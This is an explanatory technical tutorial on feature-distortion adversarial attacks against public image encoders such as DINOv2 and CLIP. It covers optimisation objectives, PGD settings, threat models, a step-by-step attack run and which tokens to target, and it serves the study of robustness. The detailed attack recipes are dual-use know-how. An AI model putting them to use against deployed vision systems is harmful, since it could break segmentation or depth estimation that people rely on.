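# Attacking image encoders without labels: feature distortion against segmentation and depth estimation

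## Image encoders, dense prediction and adversarial perturbations

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that other programs can use in place of the raw pixels. A company or university trains the encoder once on a very large collection of images and publishes its weights. Other developers can then train small networks on top of it, for example to name the object at every pixel of a street scene or to estimate the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Both are examples of dense prediction, in which a model produces an output for each pixel.

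An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a neural network fail. The classic way to find one requires the network's final output and the correct answer. A feature-distortion attack requires only the public encoder. The attacker searches for the small change that moves the encoder's feature vectors as far as possible, expecting models built on the encoder to fail too.

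### Encoder, head and tokens

The encoder $f$ turns an image $x$ into features, and a smaller network called the head, $g$, turns those features into a task's output, $g(f(x))$. Developers often freeze the encoder's weights and train only the head, which can be a single linear layer that computes one weighted sum of the features for each possible answer. In *DINOv2* (2023), which introduced a widely used family of encoders from Meta, a linear head on the largest model scored 83.0 on the Pascal VOC segmentation dataset, compared with 89.0 for the best specialised system of the time.

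That encoder has about 1.14 billion weights and produces vectors of 1,536 numbers (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025, *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*). Pascal VOC has 21 classes including background, so a linear head for it needs about 32,000 weights (1,536 × 21). Someone who downloads the encoder therefore has more than 99.99% of the finished system's weights.

Most current encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$, giving $N = HW/P^2$ patches, as the survey *Vision Transformers* (2022) describes. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, the network adds information about the patch's position, and a stack of transformer layers mixes the vectors. The output is one vector per patch, called a patch token. Because of the mixing, each patch token depends on the whole image,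 so a change in one corner can alter tokens far away.

The network also carries one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and represents the whole image. In the original vision transformer paper, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), a small network used only the class token to predict what the image showed.

A linear segmentation head works from the patch tokens. For a 512×512 image with patches of side 16, the encoder returns a 32×32 grid of tokens, and the head gives each token one score (a logit) per class. The system enlarges this score map to 512×512 by interpolating between neighbouring scores, then assigns each pixel the class with the highest score. DINOv2 uses patches of side 14, and *DINOv2 Rocks Geological Image Analysis* (2024) obtained a 40×40 map from 560×560 images. Each token mostly determines the labels of its own block of about 200 pixels, although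 interpolation blends the scores near the block's edges. No further network follows the linear layer to correct a bad token using its neighbours.

The simplest depth head in *DINOv2* joins the class token to every patch token, enlarges the grid by a factor of four and then scores 256 equal depth intervals with a linear layer. An attacker who distorts the class token therefore directly affects the depth prediction at every pixel, whereas the plain segmentation head ignores that token. This difference is a convention, and developers vary it. Pulfer and colleagues, for example, also join the class token to the patch tokens for segmentation in some of their experiments.

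In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) first tried the older encoders SimCLR and SimSiam. They found these encoders' features too poor for decent segmentation or depth estimation, so they kept only DINO and DINOv2.

### How to score a segmentation or a depth map

The standard segmentation score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. The intersection over union for one class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the ground truth assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. mIoU is the average of this ratio over all classes.

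Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 90 of road and 10 of pedestrian. The model labels all the road correctly but calls half the pedestrian road. For the pedestrian class the intersection is 5 and the union 10, so the score is 0.50. For road it is 90/95, or 0.95. The mIoU is 0.72, though 95% of the pixels are right. If the model loses the pedestrian altogether, pixel accuracy only drops to 90%, but mIoU falls to (0 + 0.90)/2 = 0.45. Small classes count as much as large ones. (In practice evaluators add up the counts over a whole dataset before dividing, and papers print the result either as 0.72 or as 72.)

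On Pascal VOC, which has 21 classes, a program that labelled every pixel "background" would have an mIoU of 0.75/21, or about 3.6 out of 100, if background covered three quarters of all pixels. An mIoU of 3 or 4 after an attack is therefore total failure, because the model does no better than a program that ignores the image.

The metric for depth estimation is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error across pixels, so lower is better. Squaring gives large errors more weight. For example, three pixels that are off by 0.1 metres and one that is off by 2 metres give an RMSE of 1.0 metres, while their average error is 0.58 metres. For scale, the linear depth heads in *DINOv2* had RMSEs between 0.30 and 0.45 metres on NYU Depth, a dataset of indoor scenes, and larger encoders did better.

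### Perturbations, budgets and projected gradient descent

An attacker with no limit could replace the whole image, so every experiment restricts how much the image can change. The limit is usually a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Image files store each colour channel of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets each of those numbers change by at most 8. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat the attack as an optimisation problem, which is to find the permitted change that maximises some loss $L$. They acknowledge that a per-pixel limit only roughly approximates what people can see.

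Their tool, projected gradient descent or PGD, is still the workhorse. Each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t})\right)$$

The attacker runs the current image through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which measures how the loss would change if that value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same step α. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then limits each value's total change from the original to ε, and a final clip keeps all values between 0 and 255.

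Kowalczuk and colleagues use a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255, so a pixel value of 100 can move between 92 and 108, by 2 at each step. The attack begins from a random point in that range, such as 103. If the gradient is positive for three steps, the value rises to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the value falls to 106. Crossing the whole range takes eight steps, so 20 steps are enough for any value to reach one edge and then move back to the other.

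The same loop works for any differentiable loss. A task-specific attack uses the task's own loss as $L$, while a feature-distortion attack uses a measure of how far the features have moved.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, but Mądry and colleagues give a reason to trust it. They ran the attack on five sample images from two small classification datasets, using 100,000 random starting points per image. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the loss was nearly the same for all of them. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of digits and small images, and segmentation is harder to attack because one perturbation has to fool thousands of pixels at once.

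### Why 40 dB and 8/255 are different budgets

Some papers state the size of a perturbation as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. With pixel values on the 0–255 scale,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared change per pixel value. A higher PSNR means a fainter perturbation. Where ε caps the largest change, PSNR fixes the typical one. Turning the formula round gives the root-mean-square change for each level:

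| PSNR | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels of 255 |
|---|---|
| 45 dB | 1.4 |
| 40 dB | 2.55 |
| 35 dB | 4.5 |
| 32 dB | 6.4 |
| 30.1 dB | 8.0 (every value moved by the full 8/255) |

Pulfer and colleagues cap each pixel's change at 8/255 and also aim for 40 dB in their main experiments, dropping to 32 dB for some tests in the supplement. Kowalczuk and colleagues impose only the 8/255 cap, which allows much stronger perturbations. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has about ten times the energy of one at 40 dB. An attacker who changes values by the full 8 levels can therefore change only about one value in ten and stay at 40 dB. Even the random starting point of PGD at 8/255, before any optimisation, averages about 34.8 dB, which is already a stronger disturbance than a finished perturbation at 40 dB.

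A cap of 8/255 guarantees only that PSNR stays above roughly 30 dB. An attack's actual PSNR depends on how many pixel values it changes by the full 8/255, and papers that work with ε seldom report PSNR. So if one method leaves an mIoU of 1 at 8/255 and another leaves 10 at 40 dB, these results don't show which method is better.

### Task-specific attacks as yardsticks

Researchers judge how much damage a feature-distortion attack does by comparing it with an attack that uses the head, the task's loss and the correct labels. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, were among the first to attack segmentation this way, alongside two groups working at the same time on street scenes. They treated each pixel as a separate classification, gave each class a wrong class as its target, and followed the gradient for up to 200 iterations.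 This lowered the mIoU of one standard network from 65.49 to 4.09. As a control, they randomly shuffled the values of each perturbation before adding it to the image. The mIoU stayed at 65.47, which shows that the damage depended on how the noise was arranged and not just on its amount.

The usual yardstick today is SegPGD, from Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*. It fixes a waste in ordinary PGD. The natural loss for segmentation is cross-entropy averaged over all pixels, and cross-entropy keeps growing as a wrong answer becomes more confidently wrong. Pixels that the attack has already fooled therefore come to dominate the gradient, and the attack spends its steps making them worse, which changes nothing in the output. Gu and colleagues split the loss into a part for the correctly classified pixels $P^T$ and a part for the wrongly classified ones $P^F$, and weight them:

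$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j\in P^T}L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k\in P^F}L_k, \qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. With 20 steps, λ is zero at the first step, so only the pixels still classified correctly count. At step 11 they count three times as much as the misclassified pixels, and at the last step the two weights are almost equal, 0.525 and 0.475.

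Gu and colleagues found that holding λ at zero does not work well. The attack then ignores pixels that are already misclassified, and they become correctly classified again after a few more steps. The 2017 method similarly dropped each pixel from the sum once it was misclassified, which may be part of why it needed so many iterations. The exact shape of the schedule for λ matters little, since two curved schedules worked about as well as the linear one.

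SegPGD can be beaten, though. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with the pixels the model labels correctly but least confidently, then spreads to the more certain ones. On Pascal VOC, at a budget of 8/255, the paper reports more damage than SegPGD and three other attacks at every iteration count tested, with mIoU below 3% by the tenth step. These tests used conventional segmentation networks, not linear heads on a frozen encoder. Still, matching SegPGD would not show that a feature-distortion attack is as strong as possible.

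For depth the yardstick is DepthPGD, which Kowalczuk and colleagues built by running PGD on the losses that developers use to train depth heads. One term compares how the error in log-depth changes from pixel to neighbouring pixel, at several scales, and so penalises blurred or misplaced depth edges. The other works pixel by pixel. With $r_i$ the logarithm of predicted depth minus the logarithm of true depth at pixel $i$, and $n$ pixels,

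$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2 - \frac{0.85}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2}$$

and the attack maximises this plus half of the edge term. (The paper's appendix prints the second sum without its square, evidently a slip, since the square is what discounts an error of overall scale.)

With that discount, if the model doubles every depth in the image, the pixel loss is only 0.27, although each $r_i$ is 0.69. If it doubles half the depths and halves the rest, the loss is 0.69. RMSE has no such discount and counts a uniform doubling in full. DepthPGD therefore pushes towards scrambling relative depths, while the published score measures raw error in metres. So even the attacker with full knowledge is maximising a proxy, and maximising RMSE directly might do more damage than the DepthPGD figures suggest.

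### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. Black-box attackers often use a transfer attack, in which they compute the perturbation on a source model they have full access to and try it on a different target model.

A feature-distortion attacker's access falls between white-box and black-box. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) sets out a threat model that later papers follow closely. The attacker has bought or downloaded the encoder, but knows neither the data it was trained on nor the task it is being used for. This gives the attacker white-box access to the encoder but less than black-box access to the task head, which the attacker cannot even query. The attacker also has the image to be perturbed,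 but no labels for it. The downstream developer may retrain the head or the encoder itself. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that the developer has complete control over fine-tuning, including the structure of the head, but none over how the encoder was pre-trained.

*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) distinguishes an insider who has the encoder and its training images, an outsider who has the encoder and some unrelated images, and an attacker who has neither and must rely on transfer. Having the training images rather than unrelated ones matters mainly for attacks that learn one perturbation from many images, because an attacker who optimises a new perturbation for each image needs little beyond that image and the encoder.

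Attacks are usually untargeted, meaning that any wrong output counts as a success. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, use a stricter test. They choose a "threat image", push the features of other images towards its features, and count a success only when the unknown classifier gives the perturbed image and the threat image the same label. For segmentation and depth estimation, untargeted success means a lower mIoU or a higher RMSE.

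Pulfer and colleagues point out that few practitioners train their own encoder, and that the same public models are used for segmentation, depth estimation, image retrieval and question answering. This makes such attacks plausible, because the attacker can guess the encoder from a short list, and one computation may work against many products whose heads the attacker will never see.

The assumption about pixel access is the weaker one. The attacker has to control the pixel values that reach the encoder to within a few grey levels. Pulfer and colleagues concede that their perturbations are not robust to resizing or flipping, and many image pipelines resize every input before the encoder runs.

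## How a perturbation is optimised to distort features

A feature-distortion attack solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; d\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where δ is the perturbation and $d$ is some measure of how far apart two sets of features are. The formula contains no head and no label. In place of the correct answer it has $f(x)$, the features of the clean image, which anyone with the public encoder can compute. The attacker still has to choose $d$, a starting point and a step size, and published attacks differ on all three.

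### Distance or angle

Kowalczuk and colleagues use EmbedAttack, which takes $d$ to be the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the feature values. For segmentation and depth estimation, they apply it to the patch tokens. In *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, Croce and Hein (2023) maximise the square of this distance, $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2$, to attack models that segment whatever object the user points at.

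For PGD on a single image this is the same objective. The gradient of the squared distance is the gradient of the distance multiplied by a positive number, and PGD only uses the gradient's sign. With the same starting point and step size, both versions therefore produce the same perturbation. (The square does matter when an attacker adds up the distances for many images to find one universal perturbation, because images whose features have already moved far then count for more.)

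A similar imbalance exists among the tokens of one image. Other things equal, a token that has moved ten times as far as its neighbour contributes ten times as much to the gradient. SegPGD corrects a similar problem in the segmentation loss, where pixels that are already wrong dominate the gradient, but EmbedAttack has no such correction for tokens.

The main alternative to distance is cosine similarity, which measures only the angle between two vectors:

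$$\cos(z,z_0)=\frac{z\cdot z_0}{\|z\|\,\|z_0\|}$$

The attacker minimises cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two feature vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Doubling the feature vector (3, 4) to (6, 8) gives an ℓ2 distance of 5 from the original but leaves the cosine at 1. Turning the original by 90 degrees to (−4, 3) gives a distance of 7.1 and a cosine of 0.

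For a linear segmentation head with no constant terms, doubling the features doubles every class score, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. An attack that maximises ℓ2 distance can therefore use part of its perturbation budget to lengthen feature vectors without changing any label. An attack on cosine similarity gains nothing from lengthening alone, because it leaves the similarity unchanged.

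For many vision transformers the two objectives are closer than this example suggests. These networks usually end with a normalisation layer that gives every token the same length and then applies a learned rescaling and shift. For two vectors of equal length $r$,

$$\|z-z_0\|_2^2 = 2r^2\,\big(1-\cos(z,z_0)\big)$$

so raising the distance and lowering the cosine are the same thing. The learned rescaling and shift make this only approximate.

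### Subtracting the mean

Pulfer and colleagues use cosine similarity, but they first average the features of a set of training images to get a mean vector μ, and subtract it from both sides:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\; f(x)-\mu\big)$$

Their reason is that the features of some encoders are not centred on the origin. The features of all images then share a large offset and differ only by small additions to it.

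Suppose every image has a first feature of 10 and only the second feature varies, with an average of zero. The clean image has features (10, 1). One perturbation reverses the second feature, giving (10, −1), and another exaggerates it, giving (10, 3). Their plain cosine similarities to the clean image are 0.980 and 0.982, so an attacker minimising similarity gains almost nothing by choosing the reversal. After subtracting the mean (10, 0) from each feature vector, the similarities become −1 and 1, so the attacker gains much more by choosing the reversal.

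Centring does not change the ℓ2 distance, because μ cancels in the subtraction. In the example, both perturbations move the features a distance of 2 from their clean values.

How much does this matter in practice? Pulfer and colleagues ran the attack with and without centring on four encoders of about 85 million weights each, and measured classification accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes:

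| Encoder (ViT-B) | Clean accuracy | After attack, no centring | After attack, centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 85.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| DINOv2 | 90.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| MAE | 71.5 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| MSN | 85.8 | 10.4 | 9.9 |

Centring helps every time, but the gain exceeds half a point only for MAE, an encoder trained to rebuild hidden parts of images. The pattern also doesn't fit the explanation very well, because Pulfer and colleagues name the ViT-B version of DINO as one of the encoders whose mean lies notably far from the origin, yet centring changes its accuracy after the attack by only 0.2 points. Plain cosine similarity already causes most of the drop in accuracy, probably because moving the features far in almost any direction is enough to change the class. The comparison covers only classification, so centring could have a larger or smaller effect on segmentation.

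Centring requires a collection of images to compute μ, though they need no labels, whereas the uncentred objectives require only the image under attack.

### One run of EmbedAttack

A DINO ViT-B encoder with 16×16 patches turns a 224×224 image into a 14×14 grid of patch tokens with 768 numbers each, 150,528 in all. The following example attacks this encoder using the settings of Kowalczuk and colleagues.

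1. Run the clean image through the encoder and store its patch tokens. They stay fixed for the rest of the run.
2. Add independent random noise to every pixel value, drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255.
3. Run the perturbed image through the encoder and compute the ℓ2 distance between its tokens and the stored ones.
4. Send the gradient of this distance back through the encoder to the pixels and take one PGD step of 2/255, cut back to the budget as usual.
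5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 20 updates, then output the image.

This takes 21 forward passes through the encoder, including the one in step 1, and 20 backward passes. The attacker never runs a head, so the amount of computation does not depend on how many tasks use the encoder or how large their heads are.

After optimisation, Pulfer and colleagues also round the image to whole grey levels, save it as a PNG file and load it again before measuring the damage. An optimiser works with fractional pixel values that an image file can't hold, so this step ensures that they measure the effect of an image someone could actually send to a system.

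### Why the attack needs a random start

In a task-specific attack, the attacker can usually start from the clean image itself. Unless the model is perfectly confident in the correct answer, the cross-entropy loss has a slope there, and the first gradient points somewhere useful. A feature-distortion attack has no such slope. Write $J$ for the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each feature value changes per unit of change in each pixel value. Then

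$$\nabla_\delta\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2 \;=\; 2\,J^{\top}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)$$

At δ = 0 the bracket is zero, so every pixel's gradient is zero and PGD does not move.

Cosine similarity has the same problem. Its gradient with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_z \cos(z,z_0)=\frac{1}{\|z\|}\left(\frac{z_0}{\|z_0\|}-\cos(z,z_0)\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}\right)$$

When $z=z_0$, the cosine is 1 and the two terms cancel. Subtracting μ from both vectors does not help, because they remain equal. The gradient is zero because the squared distance is lowest and the similarity highest at the clean image, and smooth functions are flat at such points. The unsquared ℓ2 distance has a sharp point there, like the tip of a cone, so its gradient is undefined. Software returns either zero or an invalid number for this gradient, depending on how the programmer writes the distance.

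The attack starts from random noise because the gradient of the squared feature distance is zero at $\delta = 0$. The noise also affects which perturbation the attack finds. For a small $\delta$, the features change by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian, so the gradient is roughly $2J^{\top}J\delta$. Multiplying by $J^{\top}J$ amplifies the parts of the noise that lie along the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive. Power iteration, a standard method for finding the direction a matrix like this stretches most, repeats this multiplication. The early steps of PGD are roughly similar, although PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient and soon leaves the range where the approximation holds. Two runs with different noise can therefore end at different perturbations, and an attacker who has time can run several and keep the one with the largest feature distance.

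In *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) add random noise at the first iteration to create a difference in features that later iterations can enlarge.

The algorithm that Pulfer and colleagues print does not add random noise to the starting image. It sets the adversarial image equal to the original and then follows the gradient of the centred cosine similarity. That gradient is zero at the starting point, so the algorithm as printed would return the original image. Their results show that the attack works, so something must move the image off its starting point. It could be random noise that the printed version omits. If the steps use the gradient's sign, rounding error could also be enough, because the two cancelling terms in the cosine gradient may leave a tiny residue, which the sign function would turn into a full step.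 Anyone implementing the method from the paper should add the noise.

### Step sizes, fixed and adaptive

Published attacks use very different step sizes. Naseer and colleagues publish an update rule that moves each pixel value by the whole budget at every iteration and then clips the result, for 100 iterations. EmbedAttack uses a step of a quarter of its budget. Pulfer and colleagues use 50 steps with a step size of 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a tenth of a grey level.

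That last setting has a side effect. If each step uses the gradient's sign, as PGD normally does, 50 steps can move a pixel value by at most 0.02, or 5.1 grey levels. The cap of 8/255 would then never come into play. (The printed algorithm multiplies the step size by the gradient itself and not its sign, in which case the distance travelled depends on how large the gradients are.)

Any fixed step size is a compromise between precision and speed. If the best value for a pixel lies between two values it can reach in steps of 2/255, the pixel moves back and forth across the best value until the run ends. Much smaller steps can bring the pixel closer to the best value, but the run may end before it gets there.

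Croce and Hein use APGD, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and shrinks them once the objective stops improving, so the attacker does not have to tune the step size by hand for each encoder and budget. They report that APGD generally does better than plain PGD. They run it for 100 steps per image, which they call a small computational budget because strong attacks often use thousands of iterations spread over several random restarts. However, the encoder they attack is large, and 100 steps already did severe damage.

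APGD only works if the objective stays the same throughout the run. When Croce and Hein search for a universal perturbation, they draw a new batch of images at each iteration. The distance can then drop just because the new images are harder to disturb, which would make APGD shrink its steps unnecessarily. They therefore use plain PGD for that search.

### Matching the features of a chosen image

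Everything so far pushes features away from where they started, with no particular destination. An attacker can instead choose a second image $x_g$, often called the guide, and pull the features towards it:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|f_k(x+\delta)-f_k(x_g)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $f_k$ is the output of layer $k$. Sabour and colleagues described an attack of this kind in 2015. According to *FDA* (Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu, 2019), it optimises an image so that one layer's features come arbitrarily close to those of a target image. The 2026 attack by Lei and colleagues, which uses a "threat image", follows the same idea.

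The optimisation loop is almost the same, except that the stored features come from the guide image and each step reduces the distance to them instead of increasing it. The clean image's features normally differ from the guide's, so the gradient at the start is not zero and the flat starting point is no longer a problem.

The two attacks differ more in their outcomes. An untargeted attack has no natural endpoint, and the attacker can't predict what the head will output. In feature matching, the best case is a distance of zero, where any head that uses only those features must give the same output as it does for the guide. A segmentation head would then output the guide's whole label map, provided the attacker matches the patch tokens position by position. With a small budget, the features usually won't fully match the guide's.

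The damage also depends on which guide the attacker picks. If two street scenes have road, sky and cars in the same places, matching one's features to the other's may hardly lower the mIoU, even if the match is perfect. An attacker who only wants to break the output has no reason to match a guide at all. Pulfer and colleagues define both targeted and untargeted attacks but study only the untargeted kind.

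As an intermediate option, the attacker can aim the features at a random vector. Croce and Hein describe an earlier attack on segmentation models that does this by raising the cosine similarity between the encoder's output and the vector. That attack also includes a loss on the full model's predictions, so it requires the head.

### Objectives for convolutional networks, 2018 to 2019

Researchers were distorting the features of convolutional networks without labels before vision transformers existed. These networks pass an image through layers of small filters, and each layer produces a feature map with one grid of activations per filter. Most of these researchers took a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and tested whether perturbations computed on it would cause failures on other tasks.

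Naseer and colleagues started from an observation about ordinary attacks on classifiers. As an attack of that kind ran for more iterations, it got better at fooling the network it was computed on, but the features moved less and the perturbation worked less well on other networks. They therefore dropped the classification loss and maximised the feature change itself, which they called neural representation distortion:

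$$\max_{x'}\;\|F_k(x')-F_k(x)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

$F_k$ is the feature map at layer $k$ of the VGG-16 classifier, where $k$ is a layer in the middle of the network. EmbedAttack used the same objective six years later, with a different network and layer.

They computed perturbations on VGG-16 and tried them on models for other tasks:

| Target model and measure | Clean | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
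|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet-Basic, segmentation of driving scenes, pixel accuracy | 79.70 | 52.48 | 32.59 |
| RetinaNet, object detection, mean average precision | 53.78 | 22.75 | 5.16 |

The larger budget is twice what most current work allows, and the segmentation score is pixel accuracy, not mIoU. Even so, these are transfer results, which are harder to achieve than damage to the encoder the victim uses. JPEG compression, a common way to remove small perturbations, made almost no difference, and pixel accuracy was 32.44 after compression at quality 75.

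Naseer and colleagues found that source networks from two other popular families, Inception and ResNet, did not allow enough distortion within the budget for the attack to work. The method was also weaker against adversarially trained networks. An attack using the classification loss reduced one such network's accuracy to 32.1%, while feature distortion reduced it only to 54.2%.

Ganeshan and colleagues took a different route in their Feature Disruptive Attack. They used a technique called feature inversion, which reconstructs an image from its features, and found that ordinary adversarial images still yielded recognisable versions of the original scene. The label had changed, but most of the information was still there. Their objective tries to remove it at every layer. At each position in layer $i$, it takes the mean activation across channels in the clean image, $C_i$, and uses that mean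 to divide the activations into a low group and a high group. The attack then maximises the sum over layers of

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\log\big\|\{\text{activations that were below } C_i\}\big\|_2-\log\big\|\{\text{activations that were above } C_i\}\big\|_2$$

The attack lowers high activations, which are assumed to represent what is in the image, and raises low ones, which are assumed to represent what is absent. Activations are assigned to these two groups using the clean image, and the groups stay fixed as the activations change. Because the objective is not a distance from the clean features, its gradient is generally not zero at the clean image.

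Ganeshan and colleagues' main test on another task used Show and Tell, a captioning system whose developers had started from the public classifier Inception-V3 and trained it for a further 2 million steps. They computed perturbations using only the public version of Inception-V3, with a budget of 8/255 and ten iterations. The captions' CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, fell from 103.21 to 4.90. The system scored 2.84 when given white noise instead of a photograph. PGD on the classifier's predicted label reduced the score only to 47.95.

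The comparison shows that attacking features damages captions far more than attacking a class label does. It does not show that the split into high and low groups works better than a plain distance, because every other attack in that test targeted the label. With access to the captioner's weights, the attack roughly matched one designed for captioning, doing more damage on three of five measures and less on the other two.

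Dispersion reduction, from the same year, uses no reference features at all. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) proposes making a feature map as flat as possible:

$$\min_{x'}\;\mathrm{std}\big(F_k(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where std is the standard deviation of the activations in the map. The objective reaches its minimum when all of them are equal. A perfectly flat map carries no information about where anything is, so a linear head reading it would give every pixel the same label. A later version of the paper, *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), argues that the method lowers any activation that is large for natural images, whatever task that activation serves. This argument covers patterns that the network signals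 with a high value, but not those it signals with a low one.

The earlier version compared layers by testing the resulting images on several classification and object detection models. For VGG-16, images made using layer conv3.3 transferred better. Naseer and colleagues had used the same layer.

A small example shows how these objectives differ. Suppose four activations at one position are (0, 1, 2, 9), so that their mean is 3 and only the 9 belongs to the high group. Here are three changes of nearly the same size:

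| Activations | ℓ2 distance (higher is better for the attacker) | Cosine similarity (lower is better) | Feature Disruptive Attack (higher is better) | Standard deviation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (0, 1, 2, 9) | 0 | 1.00 | −1.39 | 3.54 |
| Exaggerated: (0, 1, 2, 16) | 7.0 | 0.99 | −1.97 | 6.53 |
| Flattened: (3, 3, 3, 3) | 7.1 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Rearranged: (1, 3, 5, 3) | 7.1 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.41 |

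ℓ2 distance is practically the same for all three. Under the two objectives from 2019, exaggerating the strongest activation is worse for the attacker than leaving the image alone. Those two disagree about the rest, since dispersion reduction favours the flattened version and the Feature Disruptive Attack favours the rearranged one.

Both 2019 objectives suit convolutional networks of that period, whose activations are mostly zero or positive, so a large activation means the network has found some pattern. A vision transformer's output tokens contain both positive and negative values, and a strongly negative value can carry as much information as a strongly positive one. Plain distance and cosine similarity don't depend on what a high value means, which may be why EmbedAttack and Pulfer and colleagues use them again.

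## Which tokens, layers and attention maps to attack

The objectives described so far don't specify which features $f(x)$ stands for. At every layer, a vision transformer updates its class token and patch tokens and computes attention maps that control how the tokens mix. An attacker can distort any of these, and the choice greatly affects how strong the attack is. When Pulfer and colleagues varied the token and layer but kept the encoder and budget fixed, the mIoU after the attack ranged from 11.5 to 64.3.

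### Class token or patch tokens

Pulfer and colleagues attacked two sizes of DINOv2, ViT-S (21 million weights) and ViT-B (85 million), at 40 dB on Pascal VOC. For comparison, they also ran task-specific attacks through the classification and segmentation heads.

| Target of the attack | ViT-S, mIoU | ViT-S, classification accuracy | ViT-B, mIoU | ViT-B, classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
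| No attack | 81.4 | 96.3 | 80.8 | 97.0 |
| Class token | 19.2 | 7.9 | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Patch tokens | 11.6 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Class and patch tokens | 13.3 | 2.0 | 11.8 | 2.1 |
| Classification loss (task-specific) | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Segmentation loss (task-specific) | 9.2 | 40.6 | 8.9 | 43.9 |

Patch tokens are the best label-free target in every column. This is expected for segmentation, because a linear head like the one in *DINOv2* computes its class scores from the patch tokens. An attack on the patch tokens optimizes for change at every position in the image. An attack on the class token optimizes only for changes that reach that token, so patches with little influence on it may keep their correct labels.

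Even so, the class-token attack removes 62 of the 81 points on ViT-S. The class token gathers its information from the patches, so it is hard to change without also disturbing the patch tokens. Some of the damage may also be more direct. If the segmentation head uses the class token here, as it does in the transfer experiments of Pulfer and colleagues, distorting that token would directly affect every pixel.

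On ViT-S, the patch-token attack reduces classification accuracy to 0.1%, while the class-token attack leaves it at 7.9%. This is surprising because the class token seems the natural target for breaking a classifier. The classification head may read patch tokens too. In their supplement, Pulfer and colleagues represent each image by its class token joined to the average of its patch tokens, and a head trained on that vector would be exposed to both attacks.

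The same vector might explain why attacking both kinds of token works less well than attacking the patches alone. The result falls between those of the patch-token and class-token attacks. This would happen if the class token supplied half the numbers in the objective, because the attack would then focus much of its perturbation on a token that matters less to segmentation. If the attack placed one class token beside several hundred patch tokens, the class token would barely count and the result should match the patch-token attack.

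Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, found the same order on a different encoder and task. They attacked CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text, and scored the captions from LLaVA, a language model that takes CLIP's patch tokens as input. At a budget of 2/255, the CIDEr caption score fell from 115.5 to 43.6 when they attacked the class token, to 22.0 when they attacked both kinds of token, and to 10.8 when they attacked patch tokens alone.

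Mei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Under their assumptions, an attack that moves the class token by a distance $D$ moves all $n$ patch tokens together by at most about $3D/\sqrt{n}$. With 256 patch tokens that is $0.19D$, so moving the patch tokens directly by a total distance of $D$ would disturb them at least five times as much. The weakness of this comparison is its assumption that both attacks achieve the same $D$. The attacker's budget limits pixel changes, not feature changes, so a single token and a set of 256 tokens need not move equally far. The measurements are more convincing. At every budget they tried, the patch tokens moved much less when the attack targeted the class token.

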